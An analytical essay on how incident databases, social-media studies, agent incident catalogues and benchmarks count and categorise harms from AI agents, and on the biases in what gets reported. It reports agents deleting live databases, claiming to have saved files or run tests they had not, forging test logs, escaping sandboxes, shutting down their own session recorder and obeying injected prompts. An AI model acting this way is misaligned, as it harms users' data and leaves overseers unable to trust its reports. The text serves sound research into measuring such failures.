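The AI Incident Database relies on people who find a suitable news article, court filing or company notice and enter its address, date and text in a web form, which anyone can do. By 2024 the database held more than 3,300 reports from about 1,200 websites. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thanked 96 people by name for submitting them. The database's contents therefore depend on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

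An editor then checks whether the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

- Did a specific event occur, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
- Does the source establish that an AI system had a part in it, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI?
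- Was there harm or a near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source adequately support the essential facts?

The database requires a specific event, which excludes statistics such as the rate of false claims that Yang and colleagues found in coding agents' reports, because a percentage has no date or victim. Such a finding would count, at most, as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This definition groups undetected harms with harms that haven't happened.

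A deletion easily meets the requirement that the harm would not have happened without AI. The supplier's altered payment terms might not meet it, because a colleague could have mistyped them.

The collection also excludes errors that never leave testing or private drafts. For example, an invented court citation becomes an incident if a lawyer files it, but not if the lawyer catches it in a draft. Invented citations that reach a court have a good chance of being discovered because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check them. Few people have a similar reason to check an agent's changes to a price list, so an error there can affect customers without being reported.

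The database includes a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor would include a case in which a worker cut the power to a dangerous robot, but not one in which the robot detected the problem and shut itself down. If Replit's own platform had refused to run the agent's delete command, the database would probably have left the event out. Its records therefore cannot be used to estimate how often built-in safeguards prevent data loss.

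Similarly, a security flaw counts as an issue rather than an incident until an attacker uses it or comes close to harming a real target. This rule excludes most research demonstrations, which make up more than half of the Agent Incident Registry. Outages need a documented consequence, such as interrupted emergency care or a large financial loss, and thousands of complaints are not enough. The Kiro outage would have trouble qualifying if, as Amazon says, no customer contacted the company about it.

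### One event, one record

The database has one record for each event, so a later lawsuit, apology or regulator's finding is added to that record. Repeated failures are harder to handle. Paeth and colleagues point out that a language model with millions of users can affect thousands of people even if it seldom makes mistakes. Editors can record a second event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm as a "variant" of the first, but someone has to document it separately. If an agent dropped a line from a thousand companies' price lists, the database might contain one record or none.

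Each record also needs a date, but a harm that develops gradually may not have a clear one. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the harm began, or whether each family's case should count separately. Editors who cannot establish when a harm occurred may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first article, so a harm that took years to surface can look recent.

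The editors do not decide whether an allegation is true. They add words such as "reportedly" to titles, avoid guessing whose model was involved, and can explain disputed points in a note. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI had a role, they can reclassify or remove the record. Doubtful cases therefore stay in the database, but a count of records by category does not distinguish them from the rest. Paeth and colleagues describe a separate set of labels that marks each technical cause as known or merely possible. In 2024, these labels covered only 188 of the more than 750 incidents.

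Editors apply the label "AI agent systems" only when the evidence shows a system carrying out several consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. A company calling its product an agent is not enough. This keeps marketing from inflating the number of agent incidents, but news articles often leave out what the system did, so some agent incidents probably lack the label. Also searching by product name, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

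### The OECD monitor

The OECD monitor starts from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it takes stories from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. Language models made by OpenAI then sort them:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
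2. GPT-4o, a larger model, checks the rest.
3. The two models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the group takes the most common label.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using the top three articles from different outlets.
5. The same model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match.

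The OECD gives two figures for the daily output, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards, so only 1% to 3% of the AI stories are selected.

Many agent harms never become news, and the monitor can miss some that do. If an article about late payments to suppliers doesn't mention AI, Event Registry is unlikely to tag it. If a story about a shop's website failing mentions an agent only near the end, the summary may omit the agent. The later steps do not recover stories that GPT-4o mini has discarded.

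The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Most coverage of a sudden deletion fits within four days, but OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion came out in stages between 21 July and 26 August, so the monitor could have split the story into several entries. The model also writes its summary when it creates the entry, so the summary may never include a correction published a week later.

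### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC's human editors also accept public controversies, which can begin before anyone has proved a specific injury. This should make it easier to include gradual or contested harms, but it does little to capture harms that go unnoticed and so cause no controversy. The collection also depends on what its editors come across and consider important.

MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and label each incident by cause, type of risk, severity and other features. MIT states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker adds no events of its own, so even perfect labeling would miss events that nobody submitted to the database. MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

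The tracker labels about half of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors, mainly people committing fraud, are the largest risk category, and the most common purpose of the AI systems is making deepfake videos. A company planning to use an office agent would learn little from these proportions about how often the agent might alter the wrong record.

### What the news covers

Journalists' interests change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) uses software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, which Chen et al. interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. By 2019 attention had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and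 other generative AI surged. The database also added fewer reports in 2022, which Chen et al. attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a fall in incidents.

The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes. The share of coverage is growing for some themes, declining for others, and rising and falling for the rest.

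Both analyses describe only the news that reached the repositories. Finding out which harms journalists neglected would require an independent count of harms, like the death statistics that Our World in Data compared with American news coverage, and no such count exists for agent harms.

Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, though they give no figures for the imbalance. They ask editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms where feasible. They also expect the database to under-represent harms inside private organisations and harms that take the form of ordinary administration. Much of the work companies give to agents, such as updating records and answering routine requests, is ordinary administration inside a private organisation.

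### Collecting transcripts from X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to avoid relying on news coverage by searching the social network X for screenshots and links in which users showed what an AI system had said or done. They looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the system's users or developers. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction or hiding an action. They chose X partly because it has many professional users of AI and the Replit deletion first became known there.

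Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages.

| Stage | What the researchers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Had a cheap language model remove posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
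| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 score the evidence from 0 to 9, and kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Merging | Combined posts about the same event and left out experiments | 698 incidents |

The paper describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the pre-screening was deliberately lenient, and fewer than one in 200 posts passed the next stage. The scoring was much stricter. The researchers instructed Claude to score a post 0 if it had no transcript, to choose the lower score when unsure, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

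The researchers tested the scoring on a small sample of 52 posts. Claude's agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77 (weighted Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. Most of the 698 incidents were close to the threshold, with 516 scoring exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

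Many of the other incidents would probably not have made the news. Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data. Another system made up results for trading strategy tests that it had never run. The researchers found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, so their method found failures that news-based repositories had missed.

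The method still depended partly on the news, because people on X also post about what they read. The paper's examples of harm include the Kiro outage and a lawsuit reported by Reuters. Posts from October and December both mention Lemkin's database, which Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, and the researchers counted these as two incidents. They also counted a round-up of several agents' failures as one incident.

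Merging could also make the count too low. The software initially treated six unrelated deletions by Claude as one event because they involved the same product and the same kind of action. The researchers caught this by reading the posts, but they read only groups of three or more. Both kinds of mistake probably changed the total only slightly.

### The 4.9-fold rise

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the pre-screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. The share of pre-screened posts with credible evidence rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%, so more discussion of misbehaving AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase in incidents.

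More discussion therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9. But the comparison does not show that agents behaved worse. For instance, if the proportion of posts about agents able to change files had doubled, and the people posting had become 1.45 times as likely to attach a clear screenshot, those two changes would account for the whole factor (2 × 1.45 = 2.9) with no change in how often each agent misbehaved.

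New products probably explain part of the rise. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that deleted the Meta director's emails, came out in November 2025, so it can't have contributed much to the first month's 65 incidents. The researchers list nine other releases during the period, including new versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT.

Publicised cases could also have contributed. The story of the Meta director's emails produced 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts. The researchers merged these into one incident, so they did not inflate the count. But merging would not remove reports from other users who read the story, looked more closely at their own agents and posted what they found. Such reports would also come with better evidence than most posts about AI, so they could raise both the number and the share of credible posts.

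The paper's regression analysis suggests that part of the growth in incidents followed the volume of discussion. Incidents grew by about 47% a month over the whole period. After the researchers controlled for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI, the remaining trend was roughly 27% a month. This could underestimate real growth, because real incidents also cause discussion. It could also overestimate how much worse agents became, because it doesn't account for how many people were using them.

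Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies could all plausibly explain the rise. They do not claim to have separated these causes, and they call for further work. Posts on X cannot provide the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which the researchers say is needed to measure a tendency to scheme.

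### Later counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 in the year so far.

The near-doubling in July is less striking when compared with earlier months. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, which would make June unusually quiet. July's 306 is also slightly below the 319 that the researchers found in the last month their paper covers. However, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) describes the latest two months as the busiest on record, which seems inconsistent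 with a total of 158 for June. The observatory may have changed how it counts, so comparisons with the paper are unreliable. InternetUA also reports the observatory's caution that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

Other collections recorded far fewer events. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, covering AI systems of every kind (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The OECD monitor has one entry for the news that the observatory had logged more than 300 cases in July (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026) and another for the nearly 700 cases in the paper (OECD, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, 2026). These two entries together cover about a thousand cases, though some of those cases may also have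 their own entries.

### What people post

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect posts on X to over-represent coding agents and professional uses, because technology workers and AI enthusiasts are common there. Agents in health care, education and government are probably under-represented. Confidentiality may prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was worth reporting.

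The search also required an image or a link to a shared chat, so it missed people who described a failure only in words. Some failures are much easier to show in a screenshot than others. One screenshot can show, without explanation, that an agent deleted something after being told not to delete anything, but a price list with a missing line looks normal.

An agent's confession is often the most striking thing a user can post. At least six of the paper's examples include one, usually made after the user challenged the agent. Such cases depend on the user having already noticed something wrong, and a confession is weak evidence by itself, since a language model may also accept blame for something it did not do. The researchers report no clear cases in which an agent's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest that users may find such differences too subtle to notice.

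Incidents involving agents with recognisable names are also more likely to be found, because the search terms included names such as Claude, Gemini, Replit and OpenClaw, along with general words such as "AI". A traveller who did not know that an agent had changed their booking would probably complain about the company without using any of these terms.

The study did not cover ordinary mistakes. A report of an agent carelessly corrupting a file would score 1 if the cause was clearly an error, even with a good screenshot. This is reasonable in a study of scheming, but it means that the 698 incidents provide almost no evidence of how often agents damage records by accident.

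## What happens when categories are built from the reports

Three research teams published catalogues of agent incidents in 2026, and their largest categories have little in common. In the Agent Incident Registry, by Kumar and colleagues, the largest category is weaknesses that somebody reported to a vendor. In ROGUE-AI, by Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University, it is agents that obeyed instructions hidden in something they read. In the taxonomy by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, it is agents that went beyond what their users had asked.

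| Catalogue | Sources | What a record must show | Size | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press | An event or demonstrated weakness specific to agents, with a quotation from a source | 487 | Weaknesses reported to vendors (199), attacks in use (110), failures with no attacker (92) |
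| ROGUE-AI | Six rounds of web searches by AI agents | An action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker, first reported since January 2025 | 199 | Untrusted instructions (82), unchecked authority (27), goal overreach (27) |
| Carnegie Mellon taxonomy | AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database | A deployed agent's failure harmed people using or encountering it | 695 | Boundary violation (261), unclear provenance (224), undetected failure (152) |

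The registry's categories in the table describe how an event became public, while ROGUE-AI's describe why the agent's action caused harm and Carnegie Mellon's describe what went wrong between the agent and the people around it.

One event can therefore suggest different lessons. The Carnegie Mellon team files the deletion of a Meta director's emails under failed intervention, because the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. Wang, Alam and colleagues point to her long inbox, which led the agent to compress its record of the session and lose her instruction to only suggest deletions. A developer might build a better stop button after reading the first account, and a safer way of storing instructions after reading the second.

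The catalogues also admit different reports, and this affects the categories however the researchers define them.

### Realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They excluded another 52 leads from the registry because they could not retrieve a supporting source. For each record, they noted how the event became public and, separately, whether it involved realised harm.

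| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

In one of the five cases of realised harm that researchers disclosed, a researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

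In the whole registry, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations and nothing else happened, the share would fall to about 27%, even though agents would have hurt the same number of people.

The registry's main analysis covers 336 records of generative AI systems, 24% of which involved realised harm. That share depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten most prolific, the share rose to 40% (67 of the remaining 166 records), because only 14 of the 170 records from those publishers (8%) involved realised harm. They present the 40% as a test of the 24% figure rather than a correction to it.

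Records from the same publisher also tend to resemble each other, so an interval that treats all 336 records as independent is misleadingly narrow. That interval runs from 20% to 29%, while resampling whole publishers gives 15% to 38%.

The cause of an incident can also be uncertain. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable because they could not be sure whether the agent had acted, been attacked, or given advice that a person followed. Of these, 65 are in their broader set of 380 records in which an agent acted, which includes physical systems such as driverless cars. Realised harm occurred in 124 of the 380 records (33%), including 24 of the 65 debatable ones.

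The lowest possible share is 27%, which comes from moving the 24 harmful debatable records out and bringing in every harmless debatable record from outside. The opposite choices give 42%. Gathering more records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the range comes from doubt about who caused the events.

In the registry, differences in how incidents were disclosed can also be mistaken for differences between agents. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which mostly respond to a user, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are researcher disclosures, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. In a separate check on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, and the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.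 Some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records, so the check does not rule out that autonomy makes agents more harmful.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so the researchers report no measure of independent agreement. They also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

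The website of the Agent Incident Registry (2026) warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." It also offers the registry as a way to settle questions such as whether goal hijacking accounts for most incidents among agents in use. A search can settle that for the registry's own records, but one would also need to know how incidents come to be recorded there to tell whether it holds for agents in general.

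### Attacks in demonstrations and harms in use

In ROGUE-AI's records, the apparent cause of harm depends heavily on which reports are included. The largest category, untrusted instructions, accounts for 82 of the 199 eligible incidents (41%). It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email.

Wang, Alam and colleagues also divide the incidents by type of evidence. Researchers demonstrated 89 attacks on products already on sale, and 72 incidents caused harm in use. Another 28 come from vendors' own evaluations and 10 from reports about attackers' campaigns. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in use. Data loss is the most common harm in use, with 32 cases, compared with 10 each for data disclosure and escapes from a restricted environment.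 Sixty-two of the 72 incidents involved no attacker.

The most common causes of harm in use were mundane. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount, and in 21 it took a serious step that an organisation would normally require a person to confirm.

The contrast is too large for labelling errors to explain. When a language model relabelled the incidents without seeing the original labels, its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the original ones in 66 of the 72 incidents.

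But the contrast does not show that attackers rarely succeed. Data disclosure was the result of 44 of the 89 demonstrations, and a thief who copied a company's emails through its agent would want to leave no trace. Copying is also harder to notice than data loss, because the original data is still there. Two known cases could therefore mean that prompt injection is rare in practice, or that it is common and seldom noticed. Wang, Alam and colleagues' conclusion that harm in practice came mostly from agents' own decisions is well supported for the harm that people know about.

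Most of a category can also come from a few companies' decisions to disclose incidents. The goal overreach category covers agents that leave their assigned scope, tamper with tests or break out of a restricted environment. Of its 27 incidents, 21 took place in vendors' evaluation environments. If the vendors had not disclosed these, and nobody else had found out, the category would have had six incidents and would not have tied for second place.

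The mix also changed quickly. In 2025, 50 of the 63 eligible incidents (79%) involved an adversary. In the first ten months of 2026, 59 of 136 (43%) did, while incidents without one rose from 13 to 77. A list of categories written at the end of 2025 could reasonably have focused on attacks, but within a year the same method would have given a different emphasis. Wider use of agents and more reporting probably both contributed, but the counts can't separate their effects.

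### The Carnegie Mellon codebook

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon wrote their categories after reading the reports, but they started with three stages from existing design guidelines for human–AI interaction: while the agent is working, when something goes wrong, and over time. Two of the researchers sorted the first 200 incidents by assigning each breakdown to a stage and grouping similar ones within it. Failures that take place entirely between agents fall outside this scheme because the stages are defined by a person's involvement.

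Decisions about merging groups helped determine which category became the largest. At one point the team had a separate group for users who could not tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. They merged it into "boundary violation", reasoning that in both groups the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. This is sensible, but a reader who sees 261 boundary violations will probably picture agents overstepping rather than users who did not know what their agents could do.

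Once the codebook was stable, the two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 categories. An incident could belong to several categories, and the 695 incidents received 1,142 labels. High agreement means that trained people can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the reports include most of the incidents that happen.

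In the saturation check, 23 of the 280 sampled records were relevant incidents, and all 23 fitted the existing categories. If the same share (8.2%) of all 2,775 unselected records were relevant, the search would have missed about 228 incidents, and the 695 would be around three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two repositories. The absence of a new category among the 23 is reassuring but not conclusive. If one in ten of the missed incidents belonged to a new category, a sample of 23 would still contain none of them about 9% of the time (0.9^23 ≈ 0.089). If one in twenty did, the chance would be 31%. Broad categories also make saturation easier to reach, because a new kind of failure is more likely to fit one of them.

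ROGUE-AI gives a different impression because its categories are finer. It combines ten settings, such as coding or payments, with a list of causes, and 38 of the combinations contain at least one incident. Of these, 14 contain exactly one. Further searching would probably find incidents in more combinations, and Wang, Alam and colleagues describe 38 as a lower bound.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers acknowledge that neither their three search routes nor their sample from the repositories accounts for undocumented incidents, and that "failures caught inside organizations or never noticed rarely appear" in the public record. They add that the record may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. They found that failures of highly autonomous agents needed no categories of their own, but the user was involved at every step in 65% of the incidents. They accept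 that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have led to different divisions.

### Reports from GitHub

Users of coding agents can also report problems publicly by opening an "issue" on the developer's page on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures.

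The categories include several that would rarely make the news. In 86 issues an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it forged supporting evidence, such as a fake test log. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset and learned six months later, from a $2,400 bill, that it had chosen an expensive database. The services should have cost roughly $30.

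The GitHub issues still contain far more deletions than alterations, with 134 destructive operations and 10 cases of data corruption. GitHub makes it easier to publish and collect complaints, as X did for the posts in *Scheming in the wild*, and this probably explains why false claims are so well represented. Developers usually check code soon after an agent writes it and can catch false claims that way. But nobody can open an issue about a corrupted file before noticing the corruption, so the gap could reflect what agents do or what developers see.

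Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by building categories from records of what agents did. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent frameworks on two security-focused datasets and found 170 silent failures (17%), in which the software passed its tests but missed a security requirement. It sorted these by the type of failure, the agent role that introduced it, when it entered the work and where it appeared in the code. The categories include failures that a user would have had trouble noticing, but all of them concern security because the datasets do.

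A team can also build categories from imagined scenarios. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a list of workplace risks based on 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 incidents from public databases and 11 failure cases from another study. The list has 15 main categories and covers risks to workers, organisations and society. Incidents make up less than 3% of the material, so the list depends much more on what the generated scenarios happened to include than on what people report.

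### From categories to tests

Developers use tests to decide whether an agent is ready for release, so a harm missing from the categories can go untested. Kumar and colleagues used their registry to look for harms missing from InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all begin with an attacker. The cases combine 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks.

The registry divides the places where agents fail into 12 "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents, stored memory and systems of several agents. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them:

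- 434 resemble the work of an enterprise assistant.
- 434 resemble the work of a browser agent.
- 186 resemble the work of a coding agent.

InjecAgent is designed to study one kind of attack, so it reasonably leaves out cases without an attacker. The omission becomes a problem if a company treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. An agent that never obeyed a hidden instruction could get a perfect score and still delete a live database while fixing a bug.

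*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that they also concentrate too heavily on risks imposed from outside the agent and on risks that arise in interaction.

A test suite made mostly of demonstrated attacks may also make current models look safer than they are. ROGUE-AI rebuilt twelve prompt injection exploits against commercial products and ran five models on them. The models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, compared with 20% to 31% of sessions on rebuilt incidents with no attacker. Some of the difference arises because security researchers publish attacks and vendors then train against them, which doesn't happen with an ordinary mistake involving a shared database.

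At least two recent tests draw directly on incidents. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) tests coding agents for "overeager" actions, meaning steps outside what the user authorised on an otherwise ordinary task. It takes 24 types of overreach from production incidents, including the Replit and PocketOS deletions, and from risk standards, research on coding assistants and trial runs. It ranks the types in three tiers by how common they were in these sources.

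A ranking of this kind brings the reports' bias towards visible harms into the test, but Qu and colleagues limit this effect with quotas. Each type receives between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs for each combination of agent and model, so rarely reported types still get tested. Agents overreached in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. This rate doesn't apply to everyday use because the software steers runs towards the scenarios that most often cause trouble and adds some pressure to the instructions.

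In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) define eight ways an agent can hurt the organisation that deploys it and describe each as grounded in documented incidents. The examples provide less evidence of actual harm than this suggests. Of the four labelled as real cases, three are attacks on Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers had shown were possible. Only the fourth involved an actual dispute, after an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a refund the airline had not authorised. In another example, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, which was a human decision. The paper's 300 test scenarios measure whether a safety system can detect harmful actions, and Zhang and Jiang caution that they wrote them after tuning that system.

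The table compares these tests and ROGUE-AI with two that used other starting points. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived 716 tasks for *SABER* from earlier benchmarks, published software vulnerabilities and practitioners' workflows. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests how agents behave over many turns and takes its categories from EU rules and its designers' own list of risks.

| Test | Basis of its categories | Silent harms it can score |
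|---|---|---|
| SNARE | Incidents, risk standards, research and trial runs | Login details copied into files; files added or deleted without a request |
| Owner-Harm | Incidents and demonstrations | Leaks of credentials, personal data and business secrets |
| ROGUE-AI | Reported incidents | Whatever a reported incident involved, judged from files, database rows, sent mail and network records |
| SABER | Earlier tests, vulnerabilities and workflows | Leaks and unauthorised access |
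| *Boiling the Frog* | EU rules and a list of risks | Falsified records |

All three incident-based tests can score some silent harm, and they handle leaks best. In Zhang and Jiang's test, 162 of the 300 scenarios involve a leak or exposure. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, an agent is asked only to move a database to a new format. It also copies live login details into a file, and the task still counts as complete.

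Categories built from reports cover altered records less well than deleted files. Qu and colleagues' general check detects when an agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, so a wrong figure in an existing file would go undetected unless the scenario had its own check for it. Zhang and Jiang put corruption in the same category as deletion and illustrate that category with an agent wiping production directories. ROGUE-AI could detect an altered row, but its researchers rebuild only incidents that someone has reported. The test that has a category for falsified records, *Boiling the Frog*, does not draw its categories from incidents.

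Researchers' demonstrations probably explain why the tests cover leaks better than altered records. A victim may never notice a leak, but leaks still reach the catalogues because security researchers gain attention by demonstrating them. Few gain attention by showing that an agent can alter a record, for example by misplacing a decimal point. The demonstrations distort the registry's shares, but they are also some of the best evidence of unnoticed leaks. Removing them to get a truer picture of harm in use would lose much of that evidence.

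A test can include the right category of harm and still miss most cases if it checks the wrong thing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that a simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions identified by reading full records of the runs. In one run, the agent shut down the process recording its own session, and the task still counted as solved.

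One test per category is also too few. In ROGUE-AI's experiments, differences between individual rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often models caused harm, while the root cause explained 18% and the model explained 2%. Models can therefore cause harm at very different rates in two incidents with the same label, so a developer who tested a single "wrong target" scenario would learn little about the others.

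### What the categories are good for

One genuine case shows that a kind of harm can happen, whatever its share of the reports. That is enough for most of the uses that the registry's website recommends, such as designing attack scenarios and checking during an emergency whether something similar has happened before. It is also enough for the Carnegie Mellon researchers' suggestion that product teams go through the 12 categories before release and ask what users could see, stop or undo in each case.

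The defence does not cover deciding how many tests each category should get, ranking vendors, or treating a short list as complete. It also depends on the report being accurate. ROGUE-AI's source checks suggest that most reports are right about the basic event.

A separate argument is that severe, visible harms deserve priority even if they are a small share of the total. A company that can add only one safeguard this month should probably keep live credentials away from its coding agent, because losing a database can stop the business overnight. This argument works for choosing emergency protections, but it is a weaker reason to leave silent harms until later, since people judge severity partly by what they can see.

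Al Hasan and Biswas's severity scale runs from 1 to 5 and puts "silent degradation", such as an agent disabling security code to get past failing tests, at 3. Yet the $2,400 cloud bill, which came from a mistake nobody noticed for six months, scores 5. If the researchers had seen the project in its second month, they might have scored it lower or not seen a failure at all. A silent harm can thus look moderate until someone discovers how much damage it did. The review of 40 benchmarks found that few use severity in their scoring.

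ROGUE-AI offers the strongest defence, because it tests whether the causes named in reports can produce the harm. It rebuilds 96 incidents as 108 simulations, each designed to have a matched control that removes only the suspected cause. In the simulation of the Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze. The project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

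Across all the replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Wang, Alam and colleagues say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. This is a generous measure, because a single harmful session by any model counts. The stages behind it were:

- In the main runs, 57 replications produced harm at least once. In 32 of them the difference from the control was statistically significant.
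- Older or weaker models then produced the harm in 23 more, without any change to the simulation.
- Another 16 produced it after the researchers revised the simulation, for example by giving the agent more time or restoring a detail of the product.
- The remaining 12 never did. They include versions of the Kiro outage and of the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course data.

The 23 cases that only older or weaker models reproduced suggest that current models no longer make some of the reported mistakes. The results also depend on who builds the simulation. When a different AI system rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only 6 of them on whether the harm recurred. The researchers also tested two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten destructive incidents. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same incident, and both asked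 for permission in the Replit scenario.

Even so, the controls make this much better evidence about causes than a news report or an agent's own account of its mistake, and it is most useful for choosing a fix. The researchers added a note after each tool output in incidents that the models had often repeated. When the note named the danger and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. When a note of the same length was about something else, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Developers can also rerun the collection on each new model for $0.54 to $47 to see which known mistakes remain.

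The replications do not show how often the causes arise in practice, so they cannot correct the size of any category. They also cannot reveal a missing category, because each replication starts from a published report. Nobody would have replicated the case of the supplier's wrong payment terms, for example, because the accounts clerk had put the mistake down to a typing error.

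## What turns up when agent logs are searched

The accounts clerk who mistook an agent's wrong payment terms for a typing error had no reason to report them, but the edit would have been in the agent's log for as long as the company kept the log. A company that reads its agents' logs can find such harms without waiting for a complaint. It also knows how many runs it has checked, so it can calculate a rate, which incident databases can't do because they lack that denominator.

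### Sampling and scanning

The simplest method is to read a random sample of logs, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on whether any customer complained. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year, and reviewers check 1,000 at random and find that 20 damaged a record. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the agents probably damaged records in 13,000 to 31,000 runs that year.

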